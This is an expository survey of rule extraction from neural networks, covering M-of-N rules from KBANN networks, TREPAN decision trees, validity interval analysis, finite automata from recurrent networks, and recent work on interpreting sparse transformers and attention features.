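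Researchers therefore limited the search. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 output units. Towell and Shavlik calculated that, for one of their problems, even the lowest safe limit on conditions could require examining over 100,000 sets. They limited the number of rules instead and got about 300 for each problem.

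### Networks built from rules

Towell and Shavlik's alternative depended on networks built by their program KBANN from a domain theory, which is a set of rules that experts believe to be roughly correct. KBANN gives each conclusion its own unit, with strong connections from its conditions. For the rule "C if I and J", weights of 4 from I and J and a threshold of 6 would work, since both conditions together supply 8, which exceeds the threshold, and either alone supplies only 4. If a conclusion has several rules, the program adds extra units for them.

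Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules. KBANN also adds weak connections from other inputs, so that backpropagation can bring in conditions that the experts left out. The designer gives each hidden unit a name and an initial role, and training then revises that role.

### The M-of-N algorithm

Once the network is trained, the M-of-N algorithm turns it back into rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions are true". With M equal to N this is an ordinary "and", and with M equal to 1 it is an "or". The idea is that inputs with similar weights are interchangeable, so the algorithm can deal with a few groups instead of every subset. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrated the procedure with a unit Z that has seven inputs, A to G, and a threshold of 10.9:

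| Step | What the algorithm does | Result for unit Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cluster | Merges the closest groups of weights until no two groups are within 0.25 of each other | A, C and F have weights near 6, and B, D, E and G have weights near 1 |
| 2. Average | Replaces each weight with the mean of its group | Three weights of 6.1 and four of 1.1 |
| 3. Eliminate | Deletes groups that cannot matter | The group of 1.1 goes |
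| 4. Refit | Freezes the weights and retrains the biases | The threshold can stay at 10.9 |
| 5. Write | States each unit as a weighted sum and a threshold | Z if 6.1 × (number of A, C and F that are on) > 10.9 |
| 6. Simplify | Removes the numbers where it can | Z if 2 of {A, C, F} |

Step 3 is the most important step here. Two of the large weights add up to 12.2, which exceeds the threshold. One large weight and all four small ones add up to 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, which is just below it. The small weights therefore never change whether Z is on. If the threshold had been 10.4, any one of A, C and F together with all of B, D, E and G would have been enough to turn Z on.

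The algorithm also has a second, less strict way of deleting groups. For each training example, it sets one group's input to zero and checks whether this switches the unit on or off. If the unit's state doesn't change for any training example, the algorithm deletes the group. This would also delete a group that matters only for inputs missing from the training set, and the rules would then differ from the network on those inputs.

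When several groups survive, step 6 may produce more than one rule. Towell and Shavlik gave the example of a unit with a threshold of 10.0, four inputs with weights of 5.1 and three with weights of 3.5. The unit turns on if two of the four are on (10.2), if one of the four and two of the three are on (12.1), or if all three are on (10.5). If simplifying would take more than five rules, the algorithm keeps the weights and threshold. The algorithm's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections per unit, whereas the subset method's grows exponentially.

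### Tests on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested the algorithm on two problems from molecular biology. In the first, the network received 57 consecutive nucleotides, the units of DNA, and had to recognize promoters, the sites where a protein binds to start gene expression. Half of the 106 examples were promoters. The domain theory required matches to known sequences at two binding sites, about 10 and 35 nucleotides before the start of the gene, and a suitable twist of the DNA helix, called "conformation" in the rules. These rules were so strict that they recognized none of the 53 promoters and scored 50%.

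The second problem was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the DNA that a cell keeps when it makes a protein and the DNA that it cuts out. Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 of the 3,190 examples, each 60 nucleotides long. The 21 initial rules classified 61% correctly, again mostly by answering "no".

Towell and Shavlik repeated ten-fold cross-validation ten times. On promoters, the M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate than rules from the subset method and from three programs that learn or revise rules without a network, but did not differ significantly from the network. Alexander and Mozer later quoted Towell and Shavlik's accuracy on this problem as 93–96%. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules, the network and two of the three other programs did not differ significantly, and the subset rules were much less accurate.

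Fidelity was high overall but not when the network was wrong:

| Problem and method | Overall agreement | When the network is right | When the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions, subset | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions, M-of-N | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters, subset | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters, M-of-N | 99% | 98% | 10% |

(Overall agreement should lie between the other two figures, so the 99% is probably a slip or a result of averaging over runs.)

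Towell and Shavlik measured agreement on the training examples, where a trained network makes few mistakes, so most of the agreement consists of cases that both the network and the rules got right. Two classifiers that are each right on 95% of cases in a two-way choice, and whose mistakes are independent, would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90%, of cases. The last column is more informative, because it shows that when the network misclassified a promoter example, the M-of-N rules made the same mistake only one time in ten. The rules are therefore little use for explaining the network's mistakes.

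Part of the reason may be that extraction improves the network. Towell and Shavlik thought that deleting small weights removed accidental regularities the network had learned from its training examples. In earlier tests the promoter rules were more accurate than the network, but this advantage disappeared once they changed the training to reduce overfitting. Removing these regularities makes the rules better at classifying but less faithful as a description of what the network learned.

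The M-of-N rules were much more compact than the subset rules, which for promoters numbered 322, with 1,582 conditions. One printed M-of-N set had nine rules, fewer than the domain theory, and replaced a network with about 3,000 connections. Five of the nine still contained weights and thresholds, and Towell and Shavlik called the set "somewhat murky". The most interesting change was that the conformation rules had gone. A program that revises the rules directly also dropped them, so Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence about the DNA rather than a quirk of their method. But agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all learned from the same 106 examples, and all the negative examples came from a single stretch of viral DNA about 1,500 nucleotides long.

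Because nobody knew the correct rules for these problems, Towell and Shavlik also used the MONKS problems, artificial tasks whose correct rules are known. In one, an example belongs to the category if exactly two of its six features have a certain value. They damaged the correct rules in various ways, built networks from the damaged versions and trained them. In seven of the 15 versions of this task, the network never learned even its training examples, although an ordinary network could learn the task. Whenever the network did learn it, the algorithm extracted the correct rules.

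### What the extraction relied on

Two assumptions made these results possible, the first being that training does not change what the units stand for. The algorithm finds the conditions under which a unit turns on, but the unit's name comes from the domain theory. A rule headed "Minus35" therefore gives the conditions that turn on the unit that began as a detector of the site 35 nucleotides before the gene, but after training the unit may no longer detect that site.

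Towell and Shavlik reported, without giving figures, that the meanings of units were usually quite stable. They added that this assumption of stability fails when the domain theory lacks a concept that the task requires. Training then changes existing units to make up for the missing concept, and their names become misleading. This doesn't make the rules less accurate, so measuring accuracy or fidelity would not reveal it.

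The second assumption is that every unit is always close to 0 or 1. When only one of unit Z's inputs A, C and F is on, together with all four inputs with small weights, the total is 0.4 below the threshold. The rule treats Z as off, but a logistic unit would have an activity of 0.40 and would send 40% of its weight to the next unit. Small departures from 0 in the inputs also add up. If A is on and C and F are at 0.1 instead of 0, the total rises to 11.7 and Z reaches 0.69.

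A steeper logistic function keeps activities closer to 0 and 1. Multiplying the total by five before applying the function would reduce the 0.40 to 0.12. After grouping the weights, Towell and Shavlik refitted the biases using a function at least this steep. The rules they extracted thus describe a version of the network with steeper units than the one they had trained.

The M-of-N results look like what Bechtel and Richardson call complex localization, with one operation for each unit, but KBANN built this division into the network before training began. The results show that training can preserve a division into named parts, and that researchers can then extract the revised parts. A network starting from random weights might not divide the task this way, and Towell and Shavlik acknowledged that such networks violate the algorithm's assumptions.

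### Networks without built-in rules

Some earlier attempts had used ordinary networks. Baron's *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (1994) describes one by Bochereau and Bourgine, who trained a network to choose the opening bid in bridge. Four of its hidden units specialized in one suit each, and another tracked the hand's strength in points. Bochereau and Bourgine clustered and averaged the weights, much as Towell and Shavlik did later. They distinguished "hard" units, nearly always at 0 or 1, from "soft" units with intermediate activities, and could list combinations of inputs only when those inputs were hard. Baron considered the analysis too specific to bridge to provide a general method. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, dealt with intermediate activities by reasoning about intervals instead of single values.

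Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, offered a more general approach. They wrote each possible M-of-N rule as a template, a list of weights that would implement it exactly, and looked for the template closest to the unit's real weights. Their inputs were −1 or +1. A template gives each of the N relevant inputs a weight of +p, or −p if the condition is negated, gives all other inputs a weight of zero, and sets the bias to (1 + N − 2M)p. If q of the N conditions hold, the total is

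p(q − (N − q)) + p(1 + N − 2M) = p(2(q − M) + 1)

which is positive exactly when q is at least M.

Suppose a unit has weights of 5.8, −6.2, 6.0 and 0.3 from A, B, C and D, and a bias of 0.2. The template for "2 of {A, not B, C}" has weights of p, −p, p and 0, and a bias of 0. It fits best when p is 6.0, the average size of the first three weights. The squared distance between the template and the real weights is then only 0.2% of the squared length of the weight vector. Alexander and Mozer used this percentage to check the extraction. They also checked p, because a small p means the unit has intermediate activities and the rule is unreliable.

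A unit with 20 inputs could have over 46 billion M-of-N rules. But for any given N, the best one always uses the N largest weights, so the method has to compare only 110. It needs no training examples to choose between them.

On small tasks, the method found clear roles for hidden units that had started from random weights. For the MONKS problem described above, Alexander and Mozer trained a network with two hidden units. One turned on when at least two of the six features had the right value, the other when at least three did, and the output required the first to be on and the second off. The network learned these roles itself, although weight decay helped. They also extracted the expected roles for the two hidden units in the rule-and-exception task that Mozer had used with Smolensky.

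The results on real data were more mixed:

| Problem | Network's accuracy on new examples | Rules' accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 94.2% | 87.6% |
| Party affiliation of members of Congress, from their votes | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 95.8% | 95.2% |

On promoters the network was about as accurate as Towell and Shavlik's rules, so most of the shortfall came from translating the network into a single rule, "5 of" a list of nucleotides. Alexander and Mozer considered this loss of accuracy acceptable for the sake of simplicity. They also questioned whether Towell and Shavlik's rules were completely symbolic, since they contained weights and thresholds. The rules for promoters and votes refer directly to the inputs, so of these three problems only breast cancer tests whether the method can be used to interpret hidden units.

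McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky had gone further and forced the weights into a readable form during training. Their network, RuleNet, learned to rewrite strings of letters. One possible rule rewrites any string with A in first place and G in third as its third letter, its second letter and then B, so AEG becomes GEB. Baron explains that training repeatedly moved the weights to values that corresponded to a legal rule. The network recovered as many rules as the researchers had used to generate the strings, and it generalized better than an ordinary network. Towell and Shavlik objected that RuleNet's restrictions might be too tight for real problems.

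### Training transformers to be readable

Researchers have returned to shaping networks so that people can read them, now on a larger scale. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Like weight decay, this method favours simple connections, but the units are not named in advance, so researchers have to work out their meanings afterwards.

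Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could do it with all other units frozen at their average activity. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits from an ordinary model with the same overall performance. Removing only a circuit's units from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on that task.

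The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. This explanation is about as complete as the one for the symmetry network of 1986.

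Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to make a prediction they could test outside the original task. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The signal should therefore weaken in long lists, causing the model to treat nested lists as simple ones. The full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Testing fidelity on familiar examples could not have provided this kind of evidence.

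The assumption that units are two-valued is a problem here too. When Gao and colleagues replaced every activity in their circuits with one of two values, the circuits could still do many tasks, though the results were noisy. Some units clearly needed more than two values, such as one that had different levels for text outside a list, in a list and in a nested list. They could describe such a unit easily enough, but a rule that treated it as on or off would lose information.

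Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They have begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned mappings between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark.

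*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. Methods for interpreting individual weights therefore still work best on networks prepared for the purpose, as they did with KBANN.

### Rules for attention features

Other researchers write rules for parts of an ordinary language model. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) did this for GPT-2 small in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, which cites the 1995 survey. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head and tried to state when each resulting feature is active. The simplest rules have two conditions. For example, one feature is active when the current word is "then" and "If" appeared earlier.

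The number of possible rules is again a problem, because any feature of an earlier word can combine with any feature of the current one. Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 most promising features of earlier words and paired each with 100 features of the current word. They ranked the 10,000 pairs either by their weights or by how much a small change in each pair affected the output. About 100 rules per feature were enough to describe most features well, but features in later layers were harder to describe. That is a lot of rules, since Towell and Shavlik thought 300 were too many for a whole network.

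The test was also fairly easy, because Friedman and colleagues asked whether the rules could separate the texts that activated a feature most strongly from texts that didn't activate it at all, leaving out the cases in between.

Their most useful finding concerns rules with a negative condition. One feature is active at the end of web addresses unless "twitter" appears earlier, because that word draws attention away from the rest of the address. Someone who looks only at texts that activate the feature would probably miss this, but it is visible in the weights. Friedman and colleagues confirmed the general effect by adding distracting words to the start of texts. This reduced the features' activity, and adding more copies of the word reduced it further.

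## Explaining a network by querying it: decision trees and interval analysis

Writing rules for each unit tends to produce more rules as a network grows. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, pointed out that this can happen even when the larger network has learned nothing more complicated than the smaller one. Ignoring the units and describing only how the network's outputs depend on its inputs is simpler in some ways. Two methods from the mid-1990s did this. TREPAN collects the network's outputs for thousands of inputs and fits a decision tree to them. Validity interval analysis uses the weights to prove that a rule holds for every input in a given range.

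### How TREPAN grows a tree

A decision tree classifies an input by a series of tests. Each internal node contains a test, the result determines which branch to follow, and the leaf at the end gives the class. Programs such as C4.5, a standard one at the time, grow a tree from training data by choosing at each node the test that best separates the classes. But each split leaves fewer examples for choosing the next test. One of Craven's data sets describes 303 heart patients, and five even splits would leave fewer than ten on each branch.

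TREPAN, which Craven and Jude Shavlik introduced in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, doesn't have this problem, because its tree describes the network and not the disease. The network will classify any input, including a patient who never existed, so the program can make up as many examples as it needs. It works as follows:

1. It replaces the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers.
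2. It picks the node where a further test could most improve the tree's fidelity.
3. It generates synthetic inputs that would reach this node, and runs the network on them. The original experiments used at least 1,000 real and synthetic examples per test, and Craven's later ones used 10,000.
4. It chooses a test and splits the node.
5. It makes a new node a permanent leaf if a statistical test indicates that the network gives nearly all inputs there the same answer.

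The program repeats steps 2 to 5 until no nodes are left to split or the tree reaches a size limit set by the user. In step 2 it ranks each node n by

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity(n) is how often the tree agrees with the network on those inputs. Suppose that 40% of inputs reach one node, where the tree agrees with the network 95% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it agrees 60% of the time. The scores are 0.02 and 0.04, so the program splits the second node first, although fewer inputs reach it.

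The tests can have the M-of-N form. The program starts with the best single-feature test and tries adding conditions one at a time. It can keep M the same, turning "2 of {a, b}" into "2 of {a, b, c}", or raise it by one, turning "2 of {a, b, c}" into "3 of {a, b, c, d}". Craven compared this program with a version limited to single-feature tests. On DNA promoters, a tree with one M-of-N test agreed with the network more often than much larger trees of single-feature tests.

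The synthetic inputs are the weak point of the method. TREPAN draws each feature separately, according to how often its values occur in the training data, so it can combine values that never occur together. When Craven left the synthetic inputs out, fidelity fell on three of six problems, changed little on two, and improved considerably on the sixth, diagnosing faults in telephone lines. The features of that problem depend heavily on one another, and Craven concluded that the synthetic inputs had been misleading. Drawing every value with equal probability, rather than by its frequency in the training data, gave worse results, especially on the telephone problem.

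### How well the trees matched the networks

The original paper covered four problems, with fidelity between 85.7% and 95.9% on new examples. Craven's thesis extended the evaluation to six problems and allowed larger trees. In the table, a tree's size is the number of times features appear in its tests, so "2 of {a, b, c}" counts as three.

| Problem | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN size | C4.5 size |
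|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 94.1% | 70.5 | 153.3 |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 96.0% | 24.4 | 15.5 |
| NETtalk (stress only) | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% | 91.0% | 68.8 | 87.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 105.5 | 7.0 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 89.3% | 26.3 | 35.0 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 29.7 | 11.2 |

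TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all six problems, significantly so on four. Craven had chosen problems on which networks did better than ordinary trees, since otherwise there would be little reason to extract a tree from a network. Comparing TREPAN with ID2-of-3+, which also uses M-of-N tests but learns directly from the data, helps separate the effect of the network from that of the tests. TREPAN was significantly more accurate than ID2-of-3+ on three problems and significantly less accurate on NETtalk, so using the network often, but not always, improved accuracy beyond what the tests alone achieved.

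Craven argued that the extracted trees were generally as comprehensible as ordinary decision trees. That is hard to accept for the promoter problem, where TREPAN's tree used 15 times as many features as C4.5's and was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The table can also be used to calculate how often a tree reproduced the network's mistakes. When there are two classes and the tree and network disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. On promoters they disagreed on 10.9% of examples, and the tree was wrong 3.2 percentage points more often, so the network alone was wrong on 3.85% of examples and the tree alone on 7.05%. The network was wrong on 9.4% in total, so the tree made the same mistake on the remaining 5.55%, or about 59% of the network's mistakes. The same calculation gives 85% for voting. Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N rules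 had reproduced only 10% of a network's mistakes on promoters, although that figure came from the training examples of a smaller data set. TREPAN's trees thus seem to describe a network's mistakes much better than the M-of-N rules did.

Fidelity counts every disagreement equally, which can be misleading. Craven applied TREPAN to a network that Robert Crites and Andrew Barto had trained to control elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. The network estimates the value of stopping and of continuing, and the elevator takes the action with the higher value. A tree with only four tests chose the same action about 90% of the time, including under traffic patterns not used to build it. Most disagreements occurred when the two values were almost equal, so the choice probably mattered little. But Craven measured agreement in situations that the network had reached. A tree in control of the elevators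 would sometimes choose differently and might reach situations where it matched the network less well.

### Proving a rule with intervals

TREPAN cannot guarantee that its tree agrees with the network on inputs it hasn't tried. Suppose a network makes an exception when 20 particular on-off input units are all on. If each unit is on half the time, independently of the others, the exception applies to about one input in a million, and 10,000 random inputs have about a 1% chance of including such a case. Thrun wanted rules that provably hold for every input they cover.

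Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, illustrate the basic idea with one unit. The unit has five on-off inputs with weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of −9. It turns on when its total input is above zero. The rule to be tested is that the unit is on whenever inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 5 is off. These three inputs and the bias give 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. Input 3 can add anything from 0 to 4, and input 4 adds nothing, so the total lies between 1 and 5. If the rule were false, the total would be zero or less for some input that the rule covers. This is impossible, so the rule is proved.

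Without the condition on input 5, the total could be anywhere from −3 to 5. Assuming the unit is off no longer leads to a contradiction, so the method does not accept the rule.

Reasoning backwards from the assumption can also show how far a rule extends. Suppose that the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and that inputs 1 and 2 are fully on. If the unit is off, then

1 + 4x₃ − 4x₅ ≤ 0

so x₅ must be at least 0.25 + x₃, and therefore at least 0.25. Any exception to the rule would have to lie in that range. The unit must then be on whenever x₅ is below 0.25, which is a more general rule than requiring input 5 to be completely off.

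Validity interval analysis extends this reasoning to networks with several layers. It gives every unit a range of possible activities, from lo to hi, using 0 to 1 when nothing more is known. Because the logistic function s always increases, each range of activity corresponds to a range of total input. For every unit i this gives two linear inequalities on the activities x_k of the layer below:

s⁻¹(lo_i) ≤ Σ_k W_ik x_k + b_i ≤ s⁻¹(hi_i)

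In the forward phase, the method calculates the smallest and largest total input that each unit could receive and narrows the unit's range accordingly. In the backward phase, it calculates the smallest and largest activity that each unit in the layer below could have without violating the inequalities. Both calculations use linear programming, a standard technique for finding the smallest and largest values of a linear quantity under linear constraints. The method alternates between the phases, and the ranges never widen.

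To test a rule, Thrun restricts the input units to the ranges in the rule's conditions and the output unit to the opposite answer. If this leaves some unit with no possible activity, no input covered by the rule can produce the opposite answer, which proves the rule.

The backward phase can prove rules that a forward calculation would miss. Suppose two hidden units have identical weights, so their activities h₁ and h₂ are always equal and lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The output unit is on when 4h₁ − 4h₂ + 1 is above zero. This total is always 1, so the unit is always on. Stephen Gallant's earlier method worked only forwards and treated the hidden units as independent. It would have to include the case h₁ = 0.1 and h₂ = 0.9, where the total is −2.2, so it could not prove that the output unit is always on.

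Thrun's method starts by assuming that the output is off, which requires h₁ to be at least 0.25 below h₂. This limits h₁ to at most 0.65 and h₂ to at least 0.35. Both units receive the same total input, so both limits apply to each unit, and both ranges shrink to 0.35–0.65. In the next round, the same 0.25 gap limits h₁ to at most 0.40 and h₂ to at least 0.60. No total input could produce both, so the assumption is false, which proves the rule.

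### Why the method misses true rules

The method can fail to find a contradiction even when a rule is true. It examines one layer of weights at a time and passes only the range of each unit to the next layer, so it loses most of the information about which activities can occur together.

For example, take two inputs that can each vary from −1 to 1, and three hidden units. The first receives x₁, the second x₂ and the third x₁ + x₂. The output unit is on when

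h₃ − h₁ − h₂ + 0.7 > 0

This is true for every possible input, and the total never falls below about 0.12. But the ranges alone allow h₁ and h₂ to be 0.7 while h₃ is 0.2, which would give −0.5. No input produces that combination, because h₁ and h₂ reach 0.7 only when both inputs are about 0.85, and h₃ is then also about 0.85. If the method assumes the output is off, it lowers the upper limit of h₃ from 0.88 to 0.76 and then stops, because no other range can shrink. It finds no contradiction, so it cannot prove the rule even though the rule is true.

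Thrun acknowledged this limitation. Analyzing several layers together could detect more rules, but he warned that efficient methods for doing so might also accept rules that the network does not follow.

His main experiment used a network that had learned to calculate the position of a robot arm from the angles of its joints. An arrangement of the joints was safe if the tip of the arm was not below the top of the table the arm stood on. Thrun started from random arrangements and widened the range of each angle as long as the method could still prove the answer. One rule required only that two of the five angles be below certain limits, and it covered 17.1% of all possible arrangements. The rules became much narrower near the boundary between safe and unsafe. The first ten covered 30.2% of the arrangements on average, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and 10,000 covered only 84.4%. The boundary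 is curved and each rule covers a rectangular block, so no finite set of rules could cover everything.

These proofs cover only the network's behavior. If the network had learned the wrong position for some arrangement, the method could prove that the network classifies that arrangement as safe even though the arm would hit the table.

### The difficulty of finding short descriptions

With on-off inputs, a finite set of rules can always describe a network exactly, but finding a short set may take too long. A rule can require each of n inputs to be on, require it to be off or leave it out, so there are 3ⁿ possible rules, or about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs. According to Zhou's *Rule Extraction* (2004), Mostefa Golea showed in 1996 that extracting rules from trained networks is NP-hard in many cases, and so is extracting them directly from data. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard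 problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Training a network first therefore does not, in general, make it easy to find good rules.

No search can find a short description of a network if none exists. For example, a tree of single-feature tests needs 1,024 leaves to determine whether an odd number of ten inputs are on, because every path must test all ten. TREPAN lets its user limit the size of the tree, which prevents endless searches but gives up any guarantee of fidelity. Craven showed that the time needed to split one node is polynomial in the number of features and examples, but he had no comparable result for the work needed to reach a given level of fidelity. Thrun remarked that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that accurate, compact rules would ever be available for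 arbitrary networks.

### Zhou's two purposes for rule extraction

By 2004 researchers routinely judged extracted rules by both their fidelity to the network and their accuracy. Zhou argued that these criteria serve different goals. They conflict whenever the network is wrong, since rules cannot both copy a mistake and correct it. Rules with perfect fidelity are exactly as accurate as the network. He and his colleagues had seen this conflict in an algorithm whose rules had high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one setting, and moderate fidelity and high accuracy in another.

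Zhou distinguished rule extraction *using* neural networks from rule extraction *for* neural networks. The first uses the network only as a tool for producing an accurate and readable classifier, so the rules' fidelity to the network is irrelevant. The second aims to understand the network, so accuracy is irrelevant, and rules more accurate than the network are even undesirable because they don't reflect how it works.

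With two classes, the accuracy of the rules and the network can differ by no more than the rate at which they disagree. At 99% fidelity, they disagree on 1% of examples, so the gap is at most one percentage point. But that 1% can include most of a good network's mistakes, which are often the cases people most want explained.

The TREPAN experiments provide evidence on both whether the method produces a good classifier and whether the resulting tree describes the network. The comparison with C4.5 addresses the first question, and TREPAN did well on it. The fidelity figures, especially the share of the network's mistakes that the tree reproduced, address the second. Zhou considered the classifier the main goal and understanding the network a secondary one.

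### What agreement leaves open about mechanism

Zhou described the second goal as understanding how a trained network works, but fidelity measures only whether the rules give the same answers as the network. *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* points out that TREPAN could also be applied to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores examples and gives a new input the class of the most similar ones. Such a classifier has no hidden units or weights. If its answers matched a network's on every input, TREPAN could produce the same tree for both, and the tree could not show which of them it came from.

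Even a decision tree that matches a network's outputs perfectly doesn't show how the network is organized internally. Lampinen and colleagues noted that networks can compute "exactly one of X and Y" through different intermediate features. The same tree would describe the behaviour of all these networks. The order of the tree's tests doesn't reveal the network's organization either, because a tree checks one condition after another while a feedforward network processes all its inputs together. Nor does a tree predict what would happen if someone removed a hidden unit. In Bechtel and Richardson's terms, it describes the behaviour that a decomposition would have to explain.

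A tree can still rule out some explanations. If changing one feature alone changes the network's answer, any account of the mechanism that omits that feature is wrong. The tree can also suggest which inputs to study when looking for the mechanism.

Validity interval analysis comes closer to the network's mechanism, because it uses every weight to calculate which ranges of hidden-unit activity are compatible with a given output. But Thrun used these ranges only to prove rules about inputs and outputs, and Zhou classified the method as pedagogical, alongside TREPAN.

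Researchers now use the term "surrogate" for a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complicated one. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) fitted a separate surrogate for each prediction, using the original model's outputs on altered versions of that prediction's input. Such a local surrogate can be much simpler than a tree for the whole network, but it applies only to similar inputs, and matching outputs still don't show that the two models work the same way.

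Work on formal proof has since found a closer connection between a network's behaviour and its mechanism. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers, then proved lower limits on their accuracy. One way to prove such a limit is to run the model on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but the length of this proof grows with the number of inputs. A shorter proof has to replace individual cases with a general argument about the weights, which is much easier for someone who knows how the model finds the largest number.

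Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it gave tighter limits. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent pattern. A short proof has to assume the worst about each error, and these assumptions add up from step to step, much as Thrun's ranges became too loose when he analyzed each layer separately.

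## Extracting finite automata from recurrent networks

If-then rules and decision trees map a single input to an output. A recurrent network's output also depends on earlier inputs, so a symbolic description of it needs some form of memory. The simplest candidate for such a description is a finite automaton.

A finite automaton has a fixed set of states, one of which is the start state, and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol. It accepts a string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. This one accepts strings with an odd number of 1s:

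| State | After reading 0 | After reading 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | No |
| Odd | Odd | Even | Yes |

A finite automaton that accepts strings with an odd number of 1s needs two states, even and odd, and starts in even. For the string 1101 it moves to odd, even, even and odd, so it accepts. It keeps no record of how many 1s there were or where they occurred. The sets of strings that finite automata can recognize are the regular languages.

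### The Reber grammar

Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained an SRN on strings from a small grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber had used to study how people learn artificial languages. A string starts at node 0 and follows one of two arrows from each node until it reaches node 5:

| Node | Possible letters and where they lead |
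|---|---|
| 0 | T to node 1, P to node 2 |
| 1 | S to node 1, X to node 3 |
| 2 | T to node 2, V to node 4 |
| 3 | X to node 2, S to node 5 |
| 4 | P to node 3, V to node 5 |
| 5 | End of string |

Every letter appears twice in the grammar, and different letters can follow each occurrence. After the first X in TXX, for example, the next letter must be S or X, but after the second it must be T or V. A network that predicts the next letter therefore has to keep track of the current node in the grammar.

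Cleeremans and colleagues trained the network, which had three hidden units, on 60,000 strings of 3 to 30 letters. They counted a letter as predicted if its output unit was above 0.3, and a string as accepted if the network predicted every letter and the end of the string. The network accepted the 0.3% of 70,000 random strings that were grammatical and rejected the rest. It also accepted all of 20,000 strings generated from the grammar, and made no mistakes on strings of more than 100 letters.

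A cluster analysis of the hidden states produced one group for each node. The group for node 5, for example, contained states that followed V and states that followed S. The network appeared to work much like the automaton, combining the current node, held in the context units, with the new letter to find the next node.

This did not happen in every network with three hidden units. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, reported that some networks represented nodes 1 and 3 with almost the same hidden state, because S or X can follow either node. But X leads to a different node from each, so these networks could not distinguish the first X from the second. The training error at each step measures only the prediction of the next letter, whereas two states of an automaton are equivalent only if they allow all the same continuations.

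### What larger hidden layers added

Even in the successful three-unit network, each group of hidden states had subgroups that depended on the path to the node, a distinction an automaton doesn't make within a state. For example, strings ending in VV, PS and SXS all lead to node 5, but their hidden states formed separate subgroups.

With 15 hidden units, the network also passed the acceptance test, but only nodes 4 and 5 still had a single group of hidden states each. The states for nodes 1, 2 and 3 split according to the preceding arrow, although it was irrelevant to the predictions. The same automaton describes the behaviour of both networks, but it closely matches the hidden states of only the smaller one, a match that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues called "rather the exception than the rule".

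Some of these extra distinctions come from the architecture. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland clustered one network's hidden states at several stages of training on a simpler grammar. Before training, the states were already grouped by letter, and within each letter by path. After 100 passes through the training strings, letters with similar continuations had moved together and the path distinctions had almost disappeared. By 700 passes, the network separated the two occurrences of the same letter. This before-and-after comparison, which Elman's study lacked, shows that the untrained network already encoded paths and that training produced the grouping by prediction.

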